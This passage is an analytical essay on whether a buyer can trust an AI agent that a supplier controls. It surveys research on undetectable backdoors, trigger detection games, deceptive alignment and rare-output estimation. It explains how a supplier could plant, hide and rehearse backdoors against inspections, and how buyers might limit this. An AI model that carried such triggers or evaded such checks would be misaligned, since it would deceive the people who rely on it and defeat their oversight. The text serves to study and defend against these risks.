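A supplier that builds its own network can try to make the agent keep the money on one order and deliver on all the others. This is a backdoor, a modification that changes the network's behaviour on a trigger (here, the chosen order) and almost nowhere else. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static from dynamic detection. Static detection means inspecting a network for a backdoor before any particular input arrives, while dynamic detection means checking whether an input that has arrived is a trigger.

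A counterparty deciding whether to rely on a promise needs static detection, because it has to decide before it pays. Dynamic detection helps only if someone can still stop the agent's action or undo it, for instance because the payment is in escrow. (The buyer can't get around this by testing its own order in advance, because the supplier may send some of the messages that reach the agent before it decides.)

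### Inspecting the network before the deal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on its own data. But the company might keep a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Whether the bank could detect this depends on how much of the classifier it can see.

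If the bank can only run the classifier, the company can put an undetectable backdoor into any model, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them. No efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm could then find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Reading the weights wouldn't help find such an input either, though it might reveal that someone had added something. This result is therefore less worrying for a counterparty that holds the weights, since an unexplained addition is reason enough to refuse the deal.

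A stronger theorem holds even if the bank can see the architecture, the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by drawing the first layer's weights at random and then adjusting only the output layer. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network of this kind from an honestly trained one. Cryptographers already rely on these problems for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, under a different assumption about how hard it is to find hidden structure in random data.

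Any efficient inspection that passes 99% of the honest networks must therefore also pass about 99% of the backdoored ones. If it passed noticeably fewer, it could be used to tell the two apart. This also applies to inspection methods that nobody has invented yet. A counterparty could still protect itself by rejecting almost every network, including honest ones, but then it would almost never buy one.

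Later work extends undetectable backdoors to deeper networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided that honest developers also scramble their finished networks cryptographically. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a class of deep networks with a random first layer. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored network in this class from one without a backdoor.

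None of the theorems in which the inspector has the weights covers a large language model trained and released in the ordinary way. A buyer of such an agent may have better prospects than the bank, but nobody has proved this.

A buyer that can't find a backdoor could try to remove it without looking for it. A little extra training may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size that further gradient descent does not change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies ways to clean a model without detecting a backdoor, and finds that for a cleaner who can only run the model, cleaning is in some cases no easier than learning the task again from fresh examples. The supplier, who runs the agent, would also have to agree to run the cleaned version.

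### A game about one input

A backdoor that nobody can find in advance may still be recognisable when someone uses it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input. This neutralises triggers that depend on small changes, if the true answers vary smoothly enough with the input. But a supplier that knows how much noise the defender adds can prepare a trigger that needs a larger change.

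In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption and study dynamic detection as a game. The game concerns functions that output 0 or 1, and it is interesting only when the output does not reveal the breach. If an agent has promised to deliver and decides not to, anyone who sees the decision knows that it is a breach. Suppose instead that the agent has promised to grade used machines honestly, as sound or defective. The buyer sees the grade before paying and can still refuse to buy, but doesn't know what grade an honest agent would have given.

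The game goes as follows:

- The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a fixed class of functions.
- Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
- The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
- A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
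- The defender has to say which pair it received.

The defender sees the full description of the function it received, which for a network means the weights. It also sees the input, the output on that input, and the value of ε. It can draw further inputs from the distribution and run the function on them, but it never sees the other function. It can win half the time by guessing.

### When the defender has unlimited time

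How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, the class might contain graders that call a machine sound if it is younger than some cut-off age and defective otherwise. One machine can get either grade, depending on the cut-off. But with two machines of different ages, no such grader can call the older one sound and the younger one defective, so the VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

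Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, then

1 − 15dε ≤ (the best defender's chance of winning) ≤ 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that neither bound falls below 1/2. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is small compared with 1/d. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, its chance is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

The method behind the lower bound combines distillation (training a new model to imitate an existing one) with ensembling (combining several models' predictions by majority vote). With these numbers, the defender draws about 200,000 random machines, records the grade the suspect function gives each one, and uses only this record to predict the grade of the machine in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, say 2,000 times, and takes the majority prediction. If that prediction differs from the suspect function's grade for the machine, the defender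 declares the machine a trigger.

This works because most batches of samples contain no sign of the backdoor. The two functions differ on at most one machine in a million, so a batch of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including one on which they differ. The other batches match the honest function exactly. A good learner given one of these matching batches mispredicts a random machine at most 0.5% of the time. After the vote, the defender wrongly flags at most about 1% of the honest cases and misses at most about 2% of the triggers.

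For a large network the guarantee is much weaker. With a billion parameters, d is around a billion, and for a trigger that affects one input in a billion the upper bound is 1/2, so an attacker that also chooses the distribution of inputs can prevent every defender from doing better than chance. The guarantee returns to 98.5% only if ε is one in a trillion. Rarer backdoors are easier for this defender to recognise but harder to find by testing. To add a very rare exception, the attacker has to make the function behave strangely, unless the class is flexible enough that a function with a few changed outputs looks as ordinary as the original. ARC adds that bounds based on the VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, so a defence that relies on learning may do better in practice.

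Christiano and colleagues also get nearly the same guarantee without training on samples, by averaging the outputs of functions close to the suspect one. But the optimal learner in their main proof takes exponential time, and a counterparty with that much time could often run the agent on every possible order.

### When the defender has to be fast

Some classes of functions have an efficient learner. The defender can use that learner in the same voting procedure and, if ε is small enough, win with high probability in polynomial time.

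This does not extend to every program. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss when the programs are Boolean circuits of polynomial size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. ARC notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

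In the hard case, the two functions differ only on the trigger, so ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 100-bit inputs. Even if d were a million, the unlimited defender would lose less than once in 10²² games, while an efficient one would have to guess. The theorem is about what happens as inputs get longer, so it does not settle the matter for any fixed length. The trigger is still random in this version, so the efficient defender loses even under the rule meant to help it.

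Cryptographers have constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues say the backdoors that use it are far from practical. The theorem therefore gives little evidence about what a supplier could do today. It is still strong evidence that no one will ever find an efficient method that recognises triggers in all networks.

A very fast defence works for decision trees. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each answer determines the next question, and the end of the path gives the output. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly random bits, that the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and that a backdoor may affect fewer than one in ten billion inputs. The defender runs the tree once on the input it received and flags that input as a trigger if the path contains 17 or more different questions.

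A path with k different questions covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, which for 17 questions is less than one in 100,000. Even if all 1,000 endpoints were that rare, together they would cover less than 1% of inputs, so the defender wrongly flags an honest tree at most 1% of the time. For the same reason, the honest tree's path to a random trigger almost always covers more than one input in 100,000. The two trees disagree on every input that follows both trees' paths to the trigger, and the share of such inputs is at least the product of the two paths' shares. To keep that product below one in ten billion, the backdoored tree's path must cover less than one input in 100,000, which takes at least 17 questions. The defender therefore wins at least 99% of the time.

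A counterparty that received a small decision tree would hardly need this test. For uniform inputs, it could calculate the exact breach probability by adding up the share of inputs that reach each endpoint where the agent breaches.

The example is still useful because the defence looks at how the function reaches its output rather than imitating its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and would like to find more of them. For Boolean formulas, an obvious candidate is to check the pattern of inputs at each gate and flag any that would be very unlikely on a random input. Their counterexample is a formula that differs from the honest one on a single input, the trigger. In one version of the formula, part of it switches on for the trigger and for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where n is the number of input bits. In an equivalent version, every pattern that a gate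 can receive has a probability of at least 1/8. With 20 input bits, the check could flag an event with a probability of about one in 500,000 in the first version but would find nothing unusual in the second. A defender might succeed by rewriting the formula first, but would have to find the right way to do so.

A heuristic explanation could also miss the trigger, even if it accurately describes what usually happens at every gate.

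### Who picks the trigger

All of these defences depend on the trigger being chosen at random. The unlimited defender's learner may err on 0.5% of machines. A random trigger is rarely one of them, but a supplier that picks the trigger can choose one.

ARC says that if the attacker can choose the trigger, the defender in general can't do better than chance. The attacker finds two functions that agree on most inputs and uses an input where they disagree as the trigger. The defender then can't tell which of the two has the backdoor.

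Christiano and colleagues give an example that fits the used machines. Suppose there are about a million machines, and every grader in the class marks exactly one of them as defective. The supplier owns the defective machine and wants to sell it. The honest grader marks that machine, while the supplier's grader marks another machine chosen at random, so the two graders disagree on only two machines in a million. The defender receives either the honest grader with a random machine, or the supplier's grader with the defective machine. In both cases it sees a grader that marks one machine as defective and a different machine that the grader marks as sound, so it wins only half the time, however much computation it uses.

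The VC dimension of this class is 1, so the unlimited defender would win more than 99.99% of the time under the original rules. Those rules require the attacker to fix the honest grader before the trigger is known, so the random trigger is almost certainly a machine that the honest grader classifies as sound. To disagree on the trigger, the backdoored grader has to mark it as defective. The defender will then notice that the machine it has to judge is the only one the grader marks as defective.

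The fast test for decision trees fails in a similar way. An honest tree may contain a long chain of questions that serves only to pick out the defective machine. A supplier that wants to sell that machine can delete the chain, which makes the path to the machine short and unremarkable.

A supplier planning a breach already knows which machine it wants to sell or which order it wants to steal, and builds the network around that choice. A random trigger would be realistic if the supplier had to fix its honest agent first and a lottery then decided which machine it would misgrade. Christiano and colleagues adopted the random trigger to break the symmetry between the two functions, because defence is impossible while that symmetry holds. They don't claim that real attackers choose triggers at random.

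Outside knowledge can also break the symmetry. If the buyer's own engineer has examined the machine, the buyer knows what grade an honest agent should give. In a sale with a promise to deliver, the buyer knows the honest action for every order, and so knows which function is honest. The buyer still has to find out whether any order makes this network breach, which is again the static detection problem.

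### Accidental and deliberate hiding

ARC uses backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. Nobody plants the trigger in that case, so it would have to arise from ordinary training. ARC thinks such training is rather unlikely to produce the cryptographic backdoor constructed in the proof, but that a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since most trained networks remain largely opaque to researchers.

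Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the objection more precise. He considers backdoors that a network can only have learned from training examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise new triggers, then a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a program that recognises them too. The network therefore cannot learn a trigger condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

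He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the secret condition depended on one of the numbers, the backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's reconstructions classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the condition depended on a secret weighting of all sixteen numbers, both stayed at about 50%, because the models had memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

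The defender in this experiment starts with labelled triggers, which a counterparty normally doesn't have. Kaneko also tried to recover triggers from the backdoored model, using an existing search tool and the exact text of the bad response. When the condition required one or two particular strings in the input, the recovered triggers worked as well as the true labels. The search took more samples for conditions with three to eight strings, and most runs failed with ten. A buyer who knows what a breach looks like could try the same search, but would have no assurance that the supplier's condition is simple enough for it to work.

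The objection has some force for accidental deception, though ARC doubts that its own defences would work there either. Training a fresh model to imitate a deceptive one could reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive. The objection also applies to some deals, such as one where a neutral party trains the network and the supplier only contributed labels. It does not apply when the supplier delivers finished weights, because the supplier could have edited them directly or tampered with the randomness used in training, and Kaneko's theorem covers neither case. Kaneko says that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method of this kind.

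### What an efficient estimator can add

The theorems apply to any polynomial-time procedure, which includes efficient heuristic estimators even though the theorems do not mention them. If such an estimator tended to return higher breach probabilities for backdoored networks than for honest ones, the counterparty could detect backdoors by comparing each estimate with a cut-off. Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger theorem rules this out for the networks it covers, so the estimates for honest and backdoored networks must look alike.

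An explanation that someone can derive efficiently from the network alone cannot reveal an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest supplier can derive one from its backdoored network, and it will look like an honest network's explanation, because any visible difference would expose the backdoor. To reveal the backdoor, an explanation would have to use other information, such as a trustworthy record of the training.

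Triggers can be so rare under the reference distribution that the honest and backdoored networks have almost the same breach probability, and the estimator may estimate both correctly. But it has difficulty when the counterparty asks about the particular input at hand.

In the game, that question is whether an honest agent would have acted differently on this input. The answer is yes in half of the rounds. An efficient estimator that can't distinguish these rounds from the others can do no better than estimate 50% every time. But a heuristic estimator will assign a very low probability to a trigger unless somebody points one out, so it will be badly wrong in half of the rounds. Searching harder for structure would not help, because no efficient search finds this trigger.

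For the buyer, this limits how much a clean inspection can reduce its suspicion. Take again the buyer who puts the chance of fraud at 2% and whose threshold is 1%. If every dishonest supplier can hide its backdoor completely, a clean inspection leaves the 2% unchanged and the buyer should decline. Suppose instead that only a quarter of them can, and that the inspection catches all the others and never flags an honest network. After a clean result, the chance of fraud is

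(0.02 × 0.25)/(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.25) ≈ 0.5%,

and the buyer should accept. The decision then depends on what share of dishonest suppliers can hide a backdoor this well, which the counterparty has to judge from what it knows about suppliers, since inspecting the network can't tell it.

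## Average risk and inputs chosen by the other side

The breach probability is an average over the reference distribution, so a counterparty that knew it exactly would still have to ask who chooses the agent's inputs. In a real sale, the supplier may set the delivery date, write some of the messages and choose when to send them, all of which are part of the input.

A supplier that says its agent won't breach could therefore mean that breaches are rare on average over orders from the reference distribution, that they are rare under every input distribution the supplier can bring about, or that no input leads to a breach. An accurate estimate of the breach probability establishes only the first claim.

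### How far the supplier can raise the risk

Write P(x) for the probability of an input x under the reference distribution, and Q(x) for its probability in the actual sale, after the supplier has done what it can. Suppose that the supplier can't make any input more than k times likelier, so that Q(x) ≤ kP(x) for every x. Adding up over the inputs on which the agent breaches gives

breach probability in the sale = Σ Q(x) ≤ k Σ P(x) = kp.

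The breach probability can rise at most k-fold. If p is one in a billion and k is one million, the breach probability is at most one in a thousand. That is acceptable to a buyer whose threshold is 1%, but not to one whose threshold is one in a million. The buyer needs kp < g/(g + l) to be safe against anything the supplier can do to the inputs.

Sometimes the supplier can reach this limit. For example, a trigger might be 64 fixed bits in a part of the input where the reference distribution makes every bit string equally likely. The trigger then has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰. If the supplier can set all 64 bits, it can send the trigger and the agent will certainly breach. Here k is 2⁶⁴ and kp is 1, so the estimate of p, though exact, gave the buyer no protection.

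The buyer can often bound k by counting the supplier's options. Suppose the buyer's part of the input keeps its reference distribution, and the supplier chooses its own part from m options that the reference distribution treats as equally likely whatever the buyer sends. Then k is at most m, even if the supplier reads the buyer's part before choosing. A choice among 30 delivery dates gives a bound of 30. A message of twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000 gives a bound of 10⁶⁰, and almost any estimate would be useless after being multiplied by that. If the supplier writes none of the input but can pick which of N randomly drawn orders reaches the agent, k is at most N.

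No finite k exists if the sale can involve inputs that the reference distribution leaves out. This happens with the model that behaves normally until 2032 if every test order has an earlier date. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use. If 1% of the reference orders were dated 2032 and were otherwise typical of that year, moving the sale to 2032 would raise the risk at most a hundredfold.

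With a wider range of inputs, however, the buyer needs an estimate a hundred times lower than before. An honest agent will also fail by accident more often as the inputs get stranger, and these accidents raise the estimate even though they aren't betrayals. Wu and Hilton's answer is to count only catastrophes so extreme that a model could not cause one by accident. That is hard to apply to a sale, because honest agents do sometimes lose parcels.

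### Breaches that exist but that nobody can find

The claim that no input leads to a breach is far stronger than any claim about averages. If orders are 1,000 bits long and all equally likely, a breach probability of one in a billion means the agent keeps the money on about 10²⁹² of them.

Even an absurdly low average may not be enough. The chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a SHA-256 output is all zeros applies to a single input. Christiano and colleagues also ask whether any 256-bit string at all gives that output. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings, so if we treat their outputs as independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

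1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Suppose that an agent keeps the money only on orders of this kind. Its estimated breach probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and yet it more likely than not has an order on which it breaches. (The 63% is itself a heuristic estimate.)

This agent poses little risk to a buyer, because finding an input with a given SHA-256 output is computationally infeasible for anyone, including the supplier. A buyer therefore doesn't need the claim that the agent can never break its commitment, as long as the supplier can't obtain the inputs on which it would.

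The supplier could instead work backwards by picking an order, computing its SHA-256 output, and building the agent to keep the money on any order with that output. The expected number of breaching orders rises from one to about two, because the supplier's own order adds to the one expected by chance. This only doubles the average risk, but the supplier now has an order that is certain to produce a breach. The buyer might find the target value in the weights and be reassured if it is all zeros, but if it is a random-looking string, the buyer can't tell whether the supplier chose the string directly or computed it from an order.

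ARC considers a similar case in its own training plan, which would search for the distribution of inputs on which a model does worst. ARC wants that search to include distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, a model might behave catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is too hard to factor. Developers would like to train this behaviour away without factoring the number. A buyer would similarly want to use an explanation to estimate how often the agent would breach its commitment if such a message arrived, without anyone having to produce the message. Nobody has an estimator that can do this for a large network.

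### Estimating rare outputs in small language models

Even the average risk can be too small to measure by random testing. Estimating it in that case is called low-probability estimation. In 2024, Wu and Hilton built the first benchmark for this task in language models. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and random English words. They drew each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. The rare event was that one particular token was the model's top prediction.

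Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probability of each output token. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, usually 256 per distribution. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs of the model, so naive sampling would almost never have produced the selected token.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token by sampling from a distribution Q that favours them, and weight each one they find by P(x)/Q(x) to correct for the bias. One method adjusts the probabilities separately at each position in the text, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the model's gradients.

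The other two methods work even if the event never occurs in the samples. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, applies the presumption of independence. It splits the network's last internal state on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

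Wu and Hilton scored an estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimated one. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
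| Search, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A method whose estimates were always about four times too low, or always about eleven times too high, would score 1.5. That is clearly better than guessing, but too imprecise when an estimate is near the buyer's threshold.

The scores also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a buyer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions with a loss that stays finite at zero. They found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated,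 most of all for those tokens.

They also added a method that works in stages. It moves through the network's possible internal states towards those that produce the token, estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next, and multiplies those chances together. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, would give an estimate of one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition but more scattered, and some were much too low. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the other model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better.

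A buyer who loses 99 from a breach and gains 1 from a delivery should choose the method that overestimates the risk of a breach. A supplier that can choose the method will prefer one that tends to return zero, and can cite the 2024 scores to defend that choice.

In these experiments, nobody had tried to hide anything. The rare tokens were by-products of ordinary training, and a search had a fair chance of finding inputs that produced them. A search has practically no chance of finding a trigger protected by a hash function such as SHA-256. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* also mentions theoretical cases in which search fails. Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't search, but when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the search methods, because the two parts of the internal state are not really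 independent. A dishonest supplier could train the network to make them even less independent.

### Matching and beating random sampling

In 2025 ARC set a more definite target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. An estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation about as long as the weights. If it has as much computing time as N random tests would take, its squared error should be no larger than the average squared error from those tests, which is the variance of the network's output divided by N.

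The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the estimator is supposed to derive its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose a rough explanation puts a network's average output at 0, and the estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. It should include those hundred outputs in the average but leave its estimate for the other inputs unchanged.

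ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some networks contain patternless detail that no explanation can describe more briefly. It hopes the same estimator would do far better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. In a sale, this estimate might be excellent and still not protect the buyer, because a supplier that controls all three conditions can make them occur together.

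So far ARC has results for random problems. In 2025 it reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the share of directions that satisfy a set of random linear constraints. The 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies a refined form of cumulant propagation to neural networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the paper proves that this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, once the network is wide enough. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials.

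In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons measure compute by counting arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

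The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, which are a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect. It remained more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly a hundred times smaller than that.

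This result is much better than anything the 2024 methods achieved, but it is for a much easier kind of network. With random weights, tracking the low-order cumulants is enough, but training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need a way to identify them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output layer. It has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

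According to the 2026 paper, if an adversary chose the network, an estimator would probably need a record of how the adversary chose it. In a sale, that record would have to come from the supplier.

### Why matching sampling is a weak standard here

Even if ARC reached its target for trained networks, a counterparty would get less from it than the name suggests. If an agent breaches with small probability p, the variance of a breach is about p, so with a budget of N random tests the standard allows a squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N. With a budget of a million tests, the estimator can therefore give the buyer a breach probability of zero for an agent that breaches on one order in two million, and still meet the standard. A supplier that can make those orders two million times more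 likely can then breach on every order.

Exposing this estimator would take a larger budget, about 1/p, which is what the buyer would have needed for plain testing under the 3/n rule. An estimator is worth using only if it beats sampling by a wide margin on the network in question, and the principle doesn't guarantee that.

If an explanation only had to support one number, it could just be that number. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer many questions about the network, one for each possible "context", and to be accurate on average over random contexts. ARC acknowledges that this requirement does not cover questions chosen by an adversary.

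Suppose the contexts are a million customers. The agent accidentally breaches on 1% of orders from nearly all of them, but always cheats ten particular customers. The estimator gives 1% for everybody. Its budget is equivalent to 1,000 tests per customer, so the standard allows an average squared error of about 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000. Being almost completely wrong about ten customers in a million produces about the same average error, so the estimator passes, or very nearly. Any of the ten could have discovered the cheating with a single test on its own orders. In this case, an estimator that matches sampling on average is much worse than sampling for the customers the agent chose to cheat.

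The theorems of 2026 are about the average error over random weights, so a buyer can't treat them as a certificate for one network from one supplier. The entry *Heuristic explanations* in an online review of AI safety research gives the target of this line of research as the "worst case", but that may describe the ambition rather than the theorems.

### Controlling what reaches the agent

Since the danger is the product kp, the counterparty can reduce k instead of p, most directly by giving the supplier fewer choices. Suppose the two sides replace free-text messages with a form that offers ten delivery dates, five carriers and four kinds of packaging. That makes 200 combinations, so a breach probability of one in a billion rises to at most one in five million.

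The form also allows an exhaustive test, which is better than a bound. Once the buyer knows its own order, it can run the network on all 200 versions of the input. If the network is deterministic and delivers every time, it can't breach on this order, however good or bad the explanation is. There were too many possible free messages to test this way. The test works only if the form is the whole input. If the network also read a clock or a hidden field, it could pass the test and still breach, and a supplier that runs the agent on its own computers could add such an input. An agent that reads only forms is also less useful, since it can't negotiate or deal with an unusual request.

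The buyer can also randomise part of what the supplier sends. Suppose each bit of a 64-bit field has a 10% chance of flipping before the agent sees it. The exact trigger then survives only 0.9⁶⁴ of the time, or about 0.1%. The supplier can respond with a looser trigger, such as one that fires when at least 48 of the 64 bits match, which survives the noise more than 99.9% of the time. But it also fires on about 4 in 100,000 random strings, compared with 5 in 10²⁰ for the exact trigger. About 77,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the looser trigger. The noise can therefore force a dishonest supplier to use triggers that are common enough to find.

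For b bits that each flip with probability d, where d is at most one half, k is at most (2(1 − d))ᵇ. With 64 bits and 10% noise, this bound is still about 2 × 10¹⁶. Reducing it to around 100,000 takes 40% noise, which would make most messages useless. Randomisation therefore suits fields whose exact content doesn't matter, such as reference numbers and time stamps. For ordinary text, the buyer would need a way to reword messages at random without changing their meaning, and k would then be hard to determine.

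Finally, the two sides can agree that the promise covers only inputs from a stated distribution. The promise then matches the estimate, but somebody has to ensure that the inputs come from that distribution. The buyer can't check this by looking at a single input. If all 64-bit strings are equally likely, the trigger is no more suspicious than any other string, and a supplier that sent it on purpose can say it came up by chance.

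So the supplier must not make the random draw itself. After it has handed over the network, each side could seal a secret random number, exchange the sealed copies, and open them together. The sum of the two numbers would set the random parts of the input, so neither side could control the result alone. A supplier that dislikes the draw might still find an excuse to call off the deal and start again. If the buyer accepts nine cancellations, the supplier has ten draws to choose from and k is at most 10. That is a small increase for a buyer whose estimate is well below its threshold. But a draw can settle only the details that the buyer doesn't care about. If the buyer needs one particular machine, and the supplier knew this when it trained the agent, the most important part of the input wasn't random.

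## Checks that depend less on the supplier

A supplier that knows which order matters can design the network around that order before any random draw, and limiting the supplier's messages doesn't prevent this. The counterparty can instead try to rely less on the supplier, and could start by writing the explanation itself.

### The buyer writes the explanation

This prevents cherry-picking, because the supplier no longer chooses which arguments the estimator receives. But it does not change the weights, and the buyer now has to pay for the search.

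ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* examines how much computation such a search would take. Once someone has defined what counts as an explanation and written a program to score one, finding a good explanation is an ordinary search problem, and the result doesn't have to make sense to a human. For a network the size of GPT-3, an early language model with 175 billion parameters, one might hope that explaining a simple fact about it, such as that the words "happy" and "smile" tend to go together, takes no more than another 175 billion parameters. A random search for the explanation would then take no longer than a random search for the network. Real training moves in small steps, so a similar condition has to hold at each step. Given a good explanation of the network before the step, the change to the explanation should be no bigger than the change to the network.

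That argument mostly helps someone who followed the training from the start. A buyer who receives finished weights has no explanation of the previous training step to build on, and would have to find all 175 billion numbers at once.

Some explanations are also longer than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity on the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC notes that such a pattern matters only if the grid is large enough for it to turn up often by chance. Someone who spends as much computing time searching for patterns as it takes to run the grid should therefore find it too. Based on examples like this, ARC conjectures that explaining a network takes no more computation than finding and running it. ARC calls the conjecture plausible but says it has no strong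 argument for the worst case.

A trigger is close to the worst case because the supplier planted it deliberately, and finding it can take vastly more work than planting it did.

The supplier can also rehearse. Suppose the buyer's search overlooks a rigged network 5% of the time and the supplier has a copy of the buyer's program. If it builds 100 rigged networks and runs the program on each, the chance that at least one gets through is

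1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%,

and that is the one it will offer. The buyer can make rehearsal harder by leaving some of the search's random choices until after it has received the weights. Against the backdoors that cryptographers have proved undetectable, no efficient search works, with or without rehearsal.

### Watching the training

ARC plans to build the explanation while the network trains. One version would start from a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, such as the labels that mark each pair of wires as "same" or "different" in the circuit that always outputs TRUE. As gradient descent adjusts the network, a second optimisation would adjust the explanation to keep its total surprise low. ARC expects that the two optimisations must run in parallel for the explanation to account for how the network, including any backdoor, came about.

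Seeing the training could help even where inspecting the finished network fails, because an attacker has to know things that the finished network hides. In ARC's hardest version of the backdoor game, the honest function is, roughly, a scrambled program that computes a random-looking bit from its input and a secret key. The backdoored function computes the same bits, except on the trigger, where it gives the opposite one. An efficient defender can't tell the two functions apart, but ARC notes that a defender with the key could do so easily. It would compute the correct bit for the input it received and compare that with the program's output, and a mismatch would expose the trigger.

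The attacker used the key to make the program, so a full record of how the program was made would contain the key. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's entire computation, as a stand-in for observing a training run. This is a reason for hope, but it is unproven because ARC does not analyse that version.

A complete training record would also give a counterparty the number of bits of selection that the supplier applied. The counterparty needs this number, B, to calculate the bound on the breach probability from surprise accounting, 2^(B − S) × q.

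For this check, the supplier has to reveal its data and methods, which may be its most valuable secrets. The buyer has to turn the training record into an explanation, which nobody knows how to do for a large network. Both sides also have to agree to the check before training starts. If the supplier only fine-tuned an older model, a record of the fine-tuning doesn't show what the older model already contained.

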